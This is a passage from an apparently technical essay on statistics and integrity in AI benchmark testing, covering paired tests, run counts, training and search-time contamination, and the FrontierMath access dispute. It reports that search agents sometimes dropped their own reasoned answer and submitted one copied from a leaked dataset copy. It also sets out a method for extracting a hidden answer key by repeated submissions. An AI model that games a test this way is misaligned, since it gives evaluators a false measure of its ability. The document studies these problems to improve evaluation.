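The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. They concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. Its gain on AIME is more than three standard errors in both years, counting only variation between runs. The result for FastCuRL is less clear. They judged that its gain did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, but by the same calculation its gain there is 2.3 standard errors.

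Other training methods held up better. OpenThinker, which was trained on another model's written-out reasoning, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from, and it kept a similar lead on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning also clearly helped models that had not yet had other training of this kind. These were all small models from early 2025. An agent that scores 98% has much less room to vary between runs, as do its rivals, but the gaps between them are also smaller.

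Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them fixed. This is fair if the tester chooses these settings using other problems, but choosing them by their scores on the test itself favors lucky runs.

### Comparing two agents on the same items

A tester who wants to know which of two agents is better should run both on every item, with the same tools and budget, and compare them item by item. Suppose agents A and B each try 30 problems once, with these results:

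| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 16 | 6 |
| A fails | 2 | 6 |

A scores 22 out of 30 (73%) and B scores 18 (60%). If the agents had taken different tests, the standard error of the 13.3-point difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 12.0 points. That figure allows for one agent getting easier problems, which can't have happened here because both took the same test. In a paired comparison, the tester subtracts B's mark from A's on each problem, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these 30 differences divided by √30, or 9.1 points.

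For marks of 0 or 1, the exact McNemar test is simpler and more reliable. It ignores the 22 problems on which the agents got the same result, because they don't help tell which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each of the other eight problems would be equally likely to favor either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2, in either direction, would then be 2 × (28 + 8 + 1)/256, or 0.29. This is the p-value. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.29 is weak evidence that the agents differ, but it is no reason to think they are equal.

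With only 30 problems, the test can detect only large differences. The smallest statistically significant lead is 6 to 0 (p = 0.03), which is a gap of 20 points on a single run of AIME.

If agents run each item several times or can earn partial credit, the tester can subtract one agent's average mark on each item from the other's and use the standard error of those differences. The tester can also check whether one item accounts for most of the lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a single-run comparison in which one set-up led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, partly because it led by 0.300 on one of them.

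Pairing and repetition work best together. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half. In an unpaired comparison of single runs, a gap must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same problems are hard for similar models, so pairing cancels much of the noise from the choice of problems. The remaining noise comes mostly from variation between runs, which averaging reduces.

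Often only total scores are public, so the paired standard error of the difference between two models has to be estimated. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, for single runs, it is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For two agents that score about 80% on 30 problems, that is about 7 points, so a gap of less than 14 points isn't significant. At 95% on GPQA Diamond, the gap has to be at least about 3 points to be significant.

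### Miller's advice on short tests

Miller recommends the paired standard error whenever two models take the same questions. He also wants papers to report the number of questions and the standard error with each score, and the difference between each pair of models with its own confidence interval. This is good advice for any test, but his formulas assume that the test has enough questions for the bell curve to apply.

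The paired formula can give the wrong answer on a benchmark of only 30 problems. Suppose A solves four problems that B fails, and B solves none that A fails. The formula gives a difference of 13.3 points with a 95% interval of about 1 to 26 points, which is significant because it excludes zero. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.125, which is not significant at the 5% level. The formula's interval is too narrow because it estimates the spread from only the four problems where the agents differ. If the agents got the same marks on every problem, the formula would give a standard error of zero.

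Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated comparisons on short tests, where paired intervals from both the usual formula and the bootstrap contained the true difference much too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian comparison, which also gives the probability that one agent is better. A simple version for the 6-to-2 split starts by assuming that A is equally likely to win any share of such disagreements, and it gives a 91% probability that A is better. Bowyer and colleagues also offer a version that needs only the two totals, 22 and 18, and it gives about 86%.

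A 91% probability sounds much stronger than a p-value of 0.29, though both come from the same eight problems. The Bayesian figure doesn't allow for the agents being exactly equal, and it counts only one direction. The McNemar test is stricter than its 5% threshold suggests. With eight disagreements, only an 8-to-0 split is significant, so it would give a false alarm less than 1% of the time. Someone who has to pick an agent today could reasonably choose A, but announcing that A is better requires more evidence.

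### Whether companies' own scores hold up

Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements for eight models to see whether companies were inflating their scores, for instance by using majority votes. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick (69.8% reported and 67% measured), and none of the gaps was significant. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores.

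That is probably right, but the test was not very sensitive. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points are about as large as chance in the choice of questions would produce, although both sides used the same 198 questions. The test would have missed a 4-point inflation for most of the models. Looking at all eight models together is a better check. The reported score was higher for six and lower for two, which gives a p-value of 0.29 by the coin-toss calculation. The average difference was about 0.7 points, so any general inflation was small. The comparison covers only one model per company, on one benchmark.

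### Planning a comparison that can find a difference

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose that on all problems of this kind, A alone solves 20% and B alone solves 6.7%, as in the example, so A is 13 points better. A single run on 30 problems would give a significant McNemar result only about 17% of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore reflect the test's low power more than the agents' relative performance.

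Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference of δ with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here ω² is the variance across items of the true difference between the agents, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the agents' within-item variances. With one run per agent on each item, the bracketed term is the variance of the item-by-item differences, which is 0.249 in the example. The formula then gives about 110 problems, and the exact test would need a few more.

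In Miller's standard example, the items range evenly from impossible to certain and the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5. That makes each σ² equal to 1/6 and ω² equal to 1/12 (Miller's paper uses 1/9 by mistake). These are the smallest differences that tests of various lengths could then detect with 80% power:

| Items | 1 run each | 10 runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
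| 30 | 33 points | 17 points | 15 points |
| 198 | 13 points | 7 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points |

Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. With the corrected ω², about 730 would be enough to detect a 3-point difference if results didn't vary randomly between runs. Few makers of expert-level tests could produce even that many. A test with 41 research problems may still be worth running, because it can detect a large difference on problems that nobody could write by the thousand, but its makers shouldn't use it to rank agents that are a few points apart. The table also understates how well a test can compare very similar agents, such as two versions of one model, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same items.

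Someone who cares only about performance on the test's own items can make up for having few items by doing more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. They assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in their experiments. For the agent tested on 30 problems, the standard deviation is 5 points, so detecting a 2-point difference would take about 100 runs per agent.

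The tester can also decide the number of runs along the way. Sun and colleagues suggest running a first batch, measuring the standard deviation s between runs, and calculating how many runs would bring the margin down to ε:

K = (1.645 × s/ε)²

The 1.645 is for a 90% interval. If K is larger than the number of runs already done, the tester does the missing runs and recalculates K. For a margin of 1 point, the four models tested needed between 73 and 116 runs on AIME 2024, but only 14 to 28 on GPQA Diamond, which has more questions. This rule is safe because it depends on the spread between runs. Continuing until one agent is significantly ahead would produce false alarms, because each check is another chance for a difference to look significant by luck.

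### Many comparisons and the best run

The same problem arises when a tester compares many agents. Twenty agents make 190 pairs. If all were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still produce nine or ten "significant" differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons, the p-value must be below 0.005. On a 30-problem test, the smallest lead that meets this standard is 9 to 0, a gap of 30 points. It is usually better to choose one or two comparisons in advance and label the rest as exploratory.

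The top score in a comparison is also likely to be partly due to luck. If 20 equally good agents each take the same test once, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the leader will on average score about 9 points above its true score. Its lead will tend to disappear in a second run, so the tester should rerun the leading agents before announcing a winner and compare them using only the new runs.

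Developers can create the same effect with a single agent by running it several times and publishing the best score. Sun and colleagues list all 64 AIME 2024 scores of R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting model in the earlier table. The scores range from 20.0% to 43.3% and average 31.2%. The first ten runs averaged 28.3%, with a best score of 40.0%. A developer who published only that best score would seem, without further training, to have a better model than DeepScaleR, which averaged 37.0% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests.

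## Deciding who may see the questions

Once a benchmark's makers publish a question, they can't make it private again, so they have to decide before the first release who may read the questions and who may read the answers. They can still publish private questions later.

### What a leak does to a short test

Training contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose an agent could solve a share p of the items by its own ability, and it also remembers the answers to a random share c of them. Its expected score is:

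c + (1 − c)p

The leak therefore adds c(1 − p) to the expected score. An agent that would solve 60% of AIME unaided, and remembers 10 of the 30 answers, can expect to score 73%. An agent that would solve only 20% gets 47% from the same leak. Contamination raises both scores and shrinks the gap between the agents from 40 points to 27. Repeated runs reduce random error but don't remove this bias.

A few leaked items matter more on a short test. If an agent remembers the answers to three problems it would otherwise have missed, its score rises by 10 percentage points on AIME but only 0.3 on a test with 1,000 items. A whole AIME contest also fits on one web page, so training data that includes one of its problems may well include them all.

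There is good evidence that contamination happens. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites an experiment with GSM1k, a set of new problems written to resemble the school problems in GSM8K. Some Phi and Mistral models were up to 13% less accurate on GSM1k than on GSM8K. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025) cites another experiment, in which researchers hid answers in MMLU and GPT-4 filled them in correctly 57% of the time, far more often than chance.

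A developer can also get an inflated score without training on any test items, by building several versions of a model and keeping the one that does best on a public test.

### AIME 2024 and the newer contests

If a model does better on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, it may have seen the older problems, or the newer contest may have been harder. *MathArena* used human contestants' results to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the top tenth of contestants got at least 10 problems right in the first year and at least 9 in the second. A model that gets 9 right in the second year should get about 10 right in the first. If it gets 13, something other than easier problems probably helped it.

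Most models scored 10% to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than human results predicted. QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 33.3% on AIME 2025, exceeded its predicted 2024 score by nearly 60%. *MathArena* made the same comparison for HMMT, a less prominent contest, and found a much smaller discrepancy. If the AIME figures are percentage points, a model that would otherwise score 60% would gain 15 points by having memorized about 11 of the 30 answers.

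The method assumes that a change in difficulty affects people and models alike. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models, nearly every model would look contaminated, and testing more models wouldn't reveal the mistake. The HMMT result makes this less likely, but each contest has only 30 problems. QwQ-32B-Preview's result is harder to explain this way, because the other models were tested on the same problems and had much smaller excesses.

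New problems can also resemble ones already online. *MathArena* used an AI search agent to look for earlier versions and found similar problems online for eight of the AIME 2025 problems, but only one from HMMT 2025. Most were easier problems that strong models would have solved anyway, so they had little effect on the results.

### Ways to restrict access

The first five rows of this table run from the loosest restriction to the strictest. The last row uses timing instead of secrecy.

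| Restriction | What it blocks | What still leaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through terms | Crawlers that can't log in, and careless reposting | Copies from anyone who ignores the terms | Almost none |
| Encrypted or password-protected file with a marker string | Crawlers that can't open the file | Decrypted copies, and single questions without the marker | Almost none |
| Public questions, withheld answers | Direct copying of the answer key | Solutions that other people post | The maintainer marks every entry, and outsiders can't check the key |
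| Public part plus private part | Training on published copies of the private part | The style and topics of the private items, and their text during tests | More items to write, and only some are open to inspection |
| Fully private, run by the maintainer | Training on published copies of any item | Text sent to model providers, and anything that staff, contributors or funders pass on | The maintainer pays for the runs, and outsiders can't audit them |
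| New contest problems, used on release | Training on the new problems by any earlier model | Older problems that resemble them | Few contests are hard enough, and the protection soon expires |

A marker string is a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in every file. AI developers can delete any training document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on a document that included it. But someone may paste a question into a forum without the marker, so a model that can't complete the string may still have seen the question.

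Click-through terms have a similar weakness, because published results can reveal text from the questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of item-by-item results, leaves out the questions because the test's makers restrict access to them. But it shows the reference answers and some model responses, which often restate the question. One response repeats a line of code that the question is about, and another names six actors and explains how the question links them. Epoch AI puts its run logs behind a CAPTCHA to keep out automated visitors, and for FrontierMath it shows logs only for the public questions.

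Withholding the answers works only if the maintainer limits the number of entries. Suppose a website marks entries for a test of 198 four-option questions and returns only the total score. A cheat first answers A to everything, then changes one answer to B. If the total rises, B is right, and if it falls, A was right. If it stays the same, one more entry decides between C and D. Repeating this for every question reveals the whole key in at most 397 entries. If the website returns a mark for each question, three entries of all A, all B and all C are enough.

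Splitting a benchmark into a public part and a private part lets developers measure their own progress, and a much higher score on the public part is a warning sign. Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, are both split this way. The warning is most reliable if the makers finish all the items first and then divide them at random, because otherwise one part may be easier. Cruz and Aji point out that developers can still tune a model to the kind of task, which raises its scores on both parts.

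New contest problems don't need to be kept secret, and they are cheap. *MathArena* spent about $2,000 on model fees for its reported experiments and, unlike *Humanity's Last Exam*, needed no prize money to attract questions. But a contest protects against contamination only for models released before it. *MathArena*'s leaderboard marks later models with a warning sign, and readers should be wary of comparing a marked model with an unmarked one.

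### Sending private questions to a model's provider

Even the strictest maintainer has to show the questions to the model, and for a closed model that means sending them to the company that made it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testers need privacy as much as the companies do, and that without it people can't fully trust the tests. The company receives only the questions, but its staff could work out the answers, or have a strong model do it.

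If a model's weights are public, the tester can run it without sending the questions to its developer. To protect its data, Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks. Requests to Fireworks failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3 instead of all 290. The smaller sample makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large for an estimate of accuracy on problems of this kind.

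Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its provider. For Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the team tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's servers therefore received all 48 private problems, including 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from the company. This is not evidence that OpenAI used them, but those 20 are "held out" only in the sense that OpenAI was never given them as a set, since their text did reach its servers. A maintainer can ask a provider not to store or train on test requests, and can keep a few items in reserve that no provider has received.

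### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, which was supposed to rule out contamination. When Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024, it didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for it. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Epoch AI had asked for permission before the launch but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December, with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Epoch AI then named its funder but still did not explain what OpenAI owned or could see.

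Epoch AI explained this early the next year in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the questions and solutions for all but a held-out set of 50. For those 50, OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch AI was still finalizing the held-out set, so it could not yet have used those problems to check o3's score. The agreement lets Epoch AI test any company's models and publish the results, but Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

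Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI admitted that the agreement had allowed it to tell them the sponsor was an AI company, and that it had not done so consistently. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the test's makers, said they should have negotiated harder for openness, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Both pointed out that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests.

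Critics replied that outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, and that a company that promises not to train on the problems could still use them to choose between versions of a model. McAleese's statement does cover that use, but only for those two models. In the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a mathematician who had contributed problems thought it unlikely that OpenAI had trained on them. The mathematician had guessed early on that an AI company was behind the project, and had drafted but never sent an email withdrawing from it.

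Epoch AI later gave exact figures in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. These figures predate the June 2026 revision of the test.

| Part | Private problems | Questions OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Epoch AI has become more open since then. It now says on the FrontierMath page that OpenAI supports the project. In *Funders*, it promises to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with companies, and lists two more FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of the data. For its newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI charges for access to the programs that check solutions, but has committed to offering it uniformly and giving nobody exclusive access. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original test, according to Epoch AI.

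### Checking GPT-5.4 Pro on the held-out problems

If OpenAI's models had learned the problems it could see, they should do better on those than on the held-out ones. GPT-5.4 Pro did the opposite on Tier 4:

| | Solved | Failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI could see | 7 | 21 | 25% |
| Held-out problems | 11 | 9 | 55% |

Epoch AI reported that the difference was not statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables like this one, shows how close it came. The test takes the 18 solved problems as given and asks how they would fall if access made no difference and the two parts were a random division of the 48. The chance that exactly k of them are among the 28 visible problems is:

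C(28, k) × C(20, 18 − k)/C(48, 18)

On average, 10.5 of the 18 would be among the visible problems. The chance of seven or fewer is 3.5%. At the high end, results of 14 or more are each no more likely than exactly seven, and their combined chance is 3.3%. Adding the two chances gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The normal approximation gives a different answer. The overall accuracy is 37.5%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/28 + 1/20)), or 14.2 points. The 30-point difference is 2.1 standard errors, for a p-value of about 0.03. The usual correction for the fact that an agent can't solve a fraction of a problem raises the p-value to 0.07. The exact test is more reliable here, so Epoch AI's description was right by the usual 0.05 standard, though only narrowly.

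The direction of the difference matters more than the p-value. Having access to problems shouldn't make a model worse at them, so either the difference was due to chance or the visible problems were harder. Results from earlier models suggest that the visible problems were harder. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 visible problems and ten of the 20 held-out ones, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, and that five of them were held out. These results aren't independent, because the models are related and were tested on the same problems, but each model solved a larger share of the held-out problems.

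A difference in difficulty could hide some contamination. If GPT-5.4 Pro could have solved only three of the visible problems unaided, four remembered answers would produce the result in the table. Epoch AI could check this by comparing scores on the two parts for models from companies with no access. If Claude and Gemini models show the same 30-point gap, it comes from the difficulty of the problems. If their gap is much larger, OpenAI's models may have had help on the visible ones.

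Even if the visible and held-out problems were equally hard, the check could detect only massive contamination. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems unaided and gets eight of the 20 held-out ones right. It would have to solve at least 20 of the 28 visible ones for the difference to be statistically significant, which would take about 15 remembered answers. GPT-5.4 Pro failed 21 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, so it hadn't memorized all of them, but the comparison can't rule out that it remembered a few.

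In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had (about 123 of 237) and 42% of the others (about 22 of 53). Contamination would produce a gap in this direction, but the p-value is about 0.17. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +25 points, so the result is compatible with both no inflation and substantial inflation.

The corrections to FrontierMath's answer key allow a sharper test for contamination. A model that had memorized the old solutions would sometimes give a wrong answer that matched the old key. The answers are hard to guess, so if OpenAI's models did this more often than other companies' models, and only on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, that would be strong evidence of contamination.

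The Tier 4 comparison is now useless for the newest models, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed only one private problem and left almost no gap to measure. But its score is good evidence of real ability, because training on the solutions OpenAI had been given can't explain its success on the held-out problems. The revision removed seven private problems from Tier 4, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems should remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them.

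### For and against secrecy

Cheng and colleagues object that a private benchmark gives its curator too much power, because the curator alone decides which models to test, which items to change and how to mark them. Suppose models A and B each solve half of a large pool of problems. A curator who picks only the problems that A solves and B fails will report 100% for A and 0% for B. Readers who can't see the pool can't detect this. A curator can also cause the same distortion unintentionally, through an innocent habit in choosing problems.

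Secrecy also makes honest mistakes last longer, as FrontierMath's long-undetected errors suggest. It can be unfair too, since OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could run most of FrontierMath on its unfinished models. With a public test, outsiders can at least repeat the measurement. Epoch AI could compare eight developers' GPQA scores with its own because it had the questions.

Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop developers from privately retrying a test. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing one. As the previous section showed, picking the best of many runs inflates a score through luck, and it does so just as much when nobody has seen the questions.

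The argument for secrecy is that looser protections, such as click-through terms and marker strings, work only when developers want a clean test, and some may not. Secrecy also makes it harder to contaminate a model by accident, which may be the more common problem. Most objections to secrecy can be addressed without publishing the questions. Outside experts can audit a sample under a confidentiality agreement, and the maintainer can limit retries and publish how many each company has had.

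For a test of a few dozen expensive problems, secrecy therefore seems worth its drawbacks while the test is in use. FrontierMath's reputation suffered mainly because Epoch AI kept its arrangement with OpenAI secret. Epoch AI could have disclosed the arrangement without revealing any problems if the contract had allowed it. A maintainer should secure the right to disclose such an arrangement before signing, and should tell contributors and readers who has the questions, who has the answers and who paid.

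### Sealed exams

Cruz and Aji propose keeping the questions secret only until the test is over. Their "LLM Olympiad" would work like this:

1. The organizers publish the rules, including the input format, budgets and scoring, but not the types of task.
2. Outside authors submit tasks, and a committee selects and checks them. Ideally, authors may not enter a model in the same round.
3. The committee encrypts the tasks and publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that would change if anyone altered it.
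4. Each entrant commits to one fixed version of its model.
5. The organizers run all the entries through the same harness, under retry rules fixed in advance.
6. They publish the scores, then the tasks, the marking code and the harness.

This deals with most objections to private tests. Entrants can't pick their best result from many tries, outsiders can eventually check every answer, and it hardly matters that providers receive the questions in step 5, because everyone will have them soon after.

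It works less well for closed models, which include most of the strongest ones. The organizers have to trust that the company's servers run the promised version, without hidden tools. They can send some questions twice to look for inconsistent behavior, but that wouldn't expose a hidden tool that works consistently. Cruz and Aji recommend reporting results for closed models separately from those for models the organizers run themselves.

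Nobody has yet tried the full procedure, but First Proof came close to parts of it in February 2026. Eleven mathematicians gave AI systems ten unpublished problems from their own research, with a time limit. OpenAI solved five, according to the headline of Harvey (2026), *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. A score of five out of ten has a Wilson interval of 24% to 76%, so even a sealed exam needs more questions. Each exam also uses up its questions, and people who can write research-level problems may not want to do so every year.

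### Publishing results item by item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends that testers publish the question, test conditions, model response and score for every item, wherever law and ethics allow. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

Such data can reveal faults that a total score hides. One set of puzzles in the archive is supposed to test deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models tended to solve them, the puzzles in each group mostly had the same answer, such as "sheep" or "wolf". The scores therefore partly reflected which animals each model tended to name.

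An obvious objection to publishing test questions is that it makes contamination worse. The paper replies that developers can't filter out questions they don't know about, and that testers can delay publication or restrict access to approved researchers. Publishing the questions helps only if developers want to filter them out. Delaying publication or restricting access is better, but an approved researcher can still leak something by accident, just as the responses to Humanity's Last Exam reveal parts of its questions.

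A private benchmark could make itself much easier to check, without revealing any question text, by publishing a table of right and wrong marks with a code number for each item. Outsiders could use the table to run the paired tests from the previous section, or to look for items that weak models solve and strong models fail. If Epoch AI published such a table for FrontierMath and marked the held-out problems, anyone could compare OpenAI's models with their rivals on those problems and on the rest. The maintainer would still have to limit submissions, because item-by-item marks make it easy to work out a multiple-choice answer key. Publishing the table should take little extra work, since the harness already records every mark.

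### Replacing items regularly

Cheng and colleagues propose replacing a fixed share of the items in every round of testing and publishing the old ones for inspection. A leak then does limited damage, and outsiders can audit the test with a delay. The drawback is that scores from different years come from different tests. Suppose a 100-item test replaces 25 items, and the leading model changes from A to B:

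| | 75 items used in both years | 25 items used in one year only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first year | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Model B, second year | 60 | 24 | 84 |

The headline score rises by 4 points, but the models did equally well on the items they shared, so the new items may just be easier than the ones they replaced. The best check is to run model A on the new items too. A maintainer should do this for a few older models each time the test changes, though it won't work for models that companies have withdrawn.

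The shared items are then the only link, and they have had the most time to leak. If B remembers the answers to three that it would otherwise have missed, its real result on them is 57, and it is worse than A. AIME has a link that doesn't depend on old items, because thousands of students take it every year and *MathArena* could use their results to adjust for difficulty. A private test of research problems has no such group of test-takers. Its maintainers could instead write more items than they need at the start, divide them at random into several sets of similar difficulty, and open a new set each year. This takes more work at the start, and the unused sets may become too easy before anyone opens them.

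## Keeping answers out of an agent's reach during the test

Restricting access to a benchmark mainly guards against training contamination. It works less well when the agent can search the web during the test. Suppose only registered researchers can download the items, but one researcher uploads a copy publicly. A model that finished training before the upload can't have learned from that copy, but an agent built on the model can paste a question into a search engine during the test, open the copy and read the answer.

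Search-time contamination occurs when an agent retrieves material derived from a test while taking it. Marker strings don't prevent this, because they only help developers keep files out of training data. Copies of a test also often lack the marker. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA whose uploaders had removed it.

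### Copies on Hugging Face

In mid-2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (which Scale AI helped create), the full 448-question GPQA (four runs per question), and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a run if any source's web address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Hugging Face is a website where researchers share datasets and models, and the official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA are gated there.

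| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

These shares of flagged runs are probably too low, because the check misses copies on other sites or under other names. It could also flag an unrelated page, since it searches for "hle", which also appears in words such as "athlete", but that should be rare.

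In some logs, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer instead. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on the flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

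The second comparison is much better because the questions are the same. It could still overstate the effect, since blocking the site also removes any legitimate material there, or understate it, since the agent may find another copy elsewhere.

A 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score by only about half a point, or 13 questions out of 2,500. That matters when models have similar scores. Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by 2.2 points on this exam.

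Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with those companies' own search tools. These agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because the tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. So two agents with web access can differ greatly in their chances of finding the answers.

### GPQA without a search tool

To find out how much the scores depended on search, Han and colleagues ran the agents under five conditions: normal search, no search, search without Hugging Face, search of Hugging Face alone, and search limited to pages from before the benchmark's release.

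Normal search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled it on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of these gains. Limiting the search to older pages also lowered the scores, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam, but they stayed well above the scores without search. Much of the benefit therefore came from pages that predated the test and so couldn't contain copies of it. The rest could have come from leaks or from useful new pages. The date filter depends on the dates recorded for each page, so it may have let in some newer pages.

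GPQA scores barely changed under any condition. These agents apparently answered most of its questions from the model's own knowledge and reasoning, which fits with GPQA's makers having chosen questions that non-experts with web access got wrong. A tester can therefore remove the risk of search-time contamination on GPQA by turning search off, with almost no effect on scores.

The steady scores don't show that GPQA is free of contamination, though, because a model that had memorized the answers in training would do just as well without search. A small leak can also leave the overall score almost unchanged. Blocking Hugging Face did lower Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on its flagged GPQA runs, but those were only 4.2% of the total, so even a 15-point drop on them would change the overall score by just 0.6 points.

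### Three grades of leak

A page's address alone doesn't show whether the agent saw the answer. A dataset page may display only the questions, while a homework site that Han and colleagues' check wouldn't flag may display the answers too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels of leak and detect each one differently.

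| Grade | What the agent retrieves | How Wang and colleagues detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address points to a benchmark or to a site that hosts test material | They match addresses against a list of sites, dataset names and keywords |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer | They find the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divide it by the question's length |
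| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | They ask a language model whether the page pairs the question's exact text with the right answer |

Human checks suggest the explicit-answer detector works well. On one set of questions, all its flags were correct, but it missed one leak in six. On another set, about 95% were correct. The metadata detector is much cruder. Its keywords include "test" and "question", so some of the pages it flagged probably had nothing to do with a benchmark.

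Wang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose full trajectories they could read. They gave it 6,803 questions from six benchmarks, nearly all of them medical. The agent found explicit answers to between 1% and 8% of the questions on five of the benchmarks, and to 24% on the sixth, MedMCQA. MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites copy them widely.

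Only finding explicit answers clearly helped the agent. On MedMCQA, it was right on about 95% of the 507 questions for which it found an explicit answer, but only 62% of the 115 for which it found the context but no answer. Accuracy was higher on four benchmarks when the agent found metadata, and lower on the other two.

Wang and colleagues conclude that search-time contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no leak at all (20.8%). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating this gap as inflation assumes that the questions with and without leaks are equally difficult.

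That assumption is doubtful. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, the same calculation gives an inflation of minus 3 points, because the agent did better on the questions without leaks. This is probably because it searched longer on hard questions and so came across more benchmark pages, not because the leaks made it worse.

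Leaving out only the 507 MedMCQA questions with explicit answers lowers the agent's score from about 87% to 85%. This drop is a more believable estimate of the inflation on that benchmark, but it still assumes the omitted questions are as hard as the rest. Han and colleagues avoided this assumption by rerunning the affected questions with the source blocked.

### Leaks also shorten runs

Wang and colleagues checked the agent's current answer after each turn. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the agent came across explicit answers 39 times. Its current answer was right in 8% of those cases at first and in 90% one turn later. Part of that jump is artificial, because they counted a turn without an answer as wrong.

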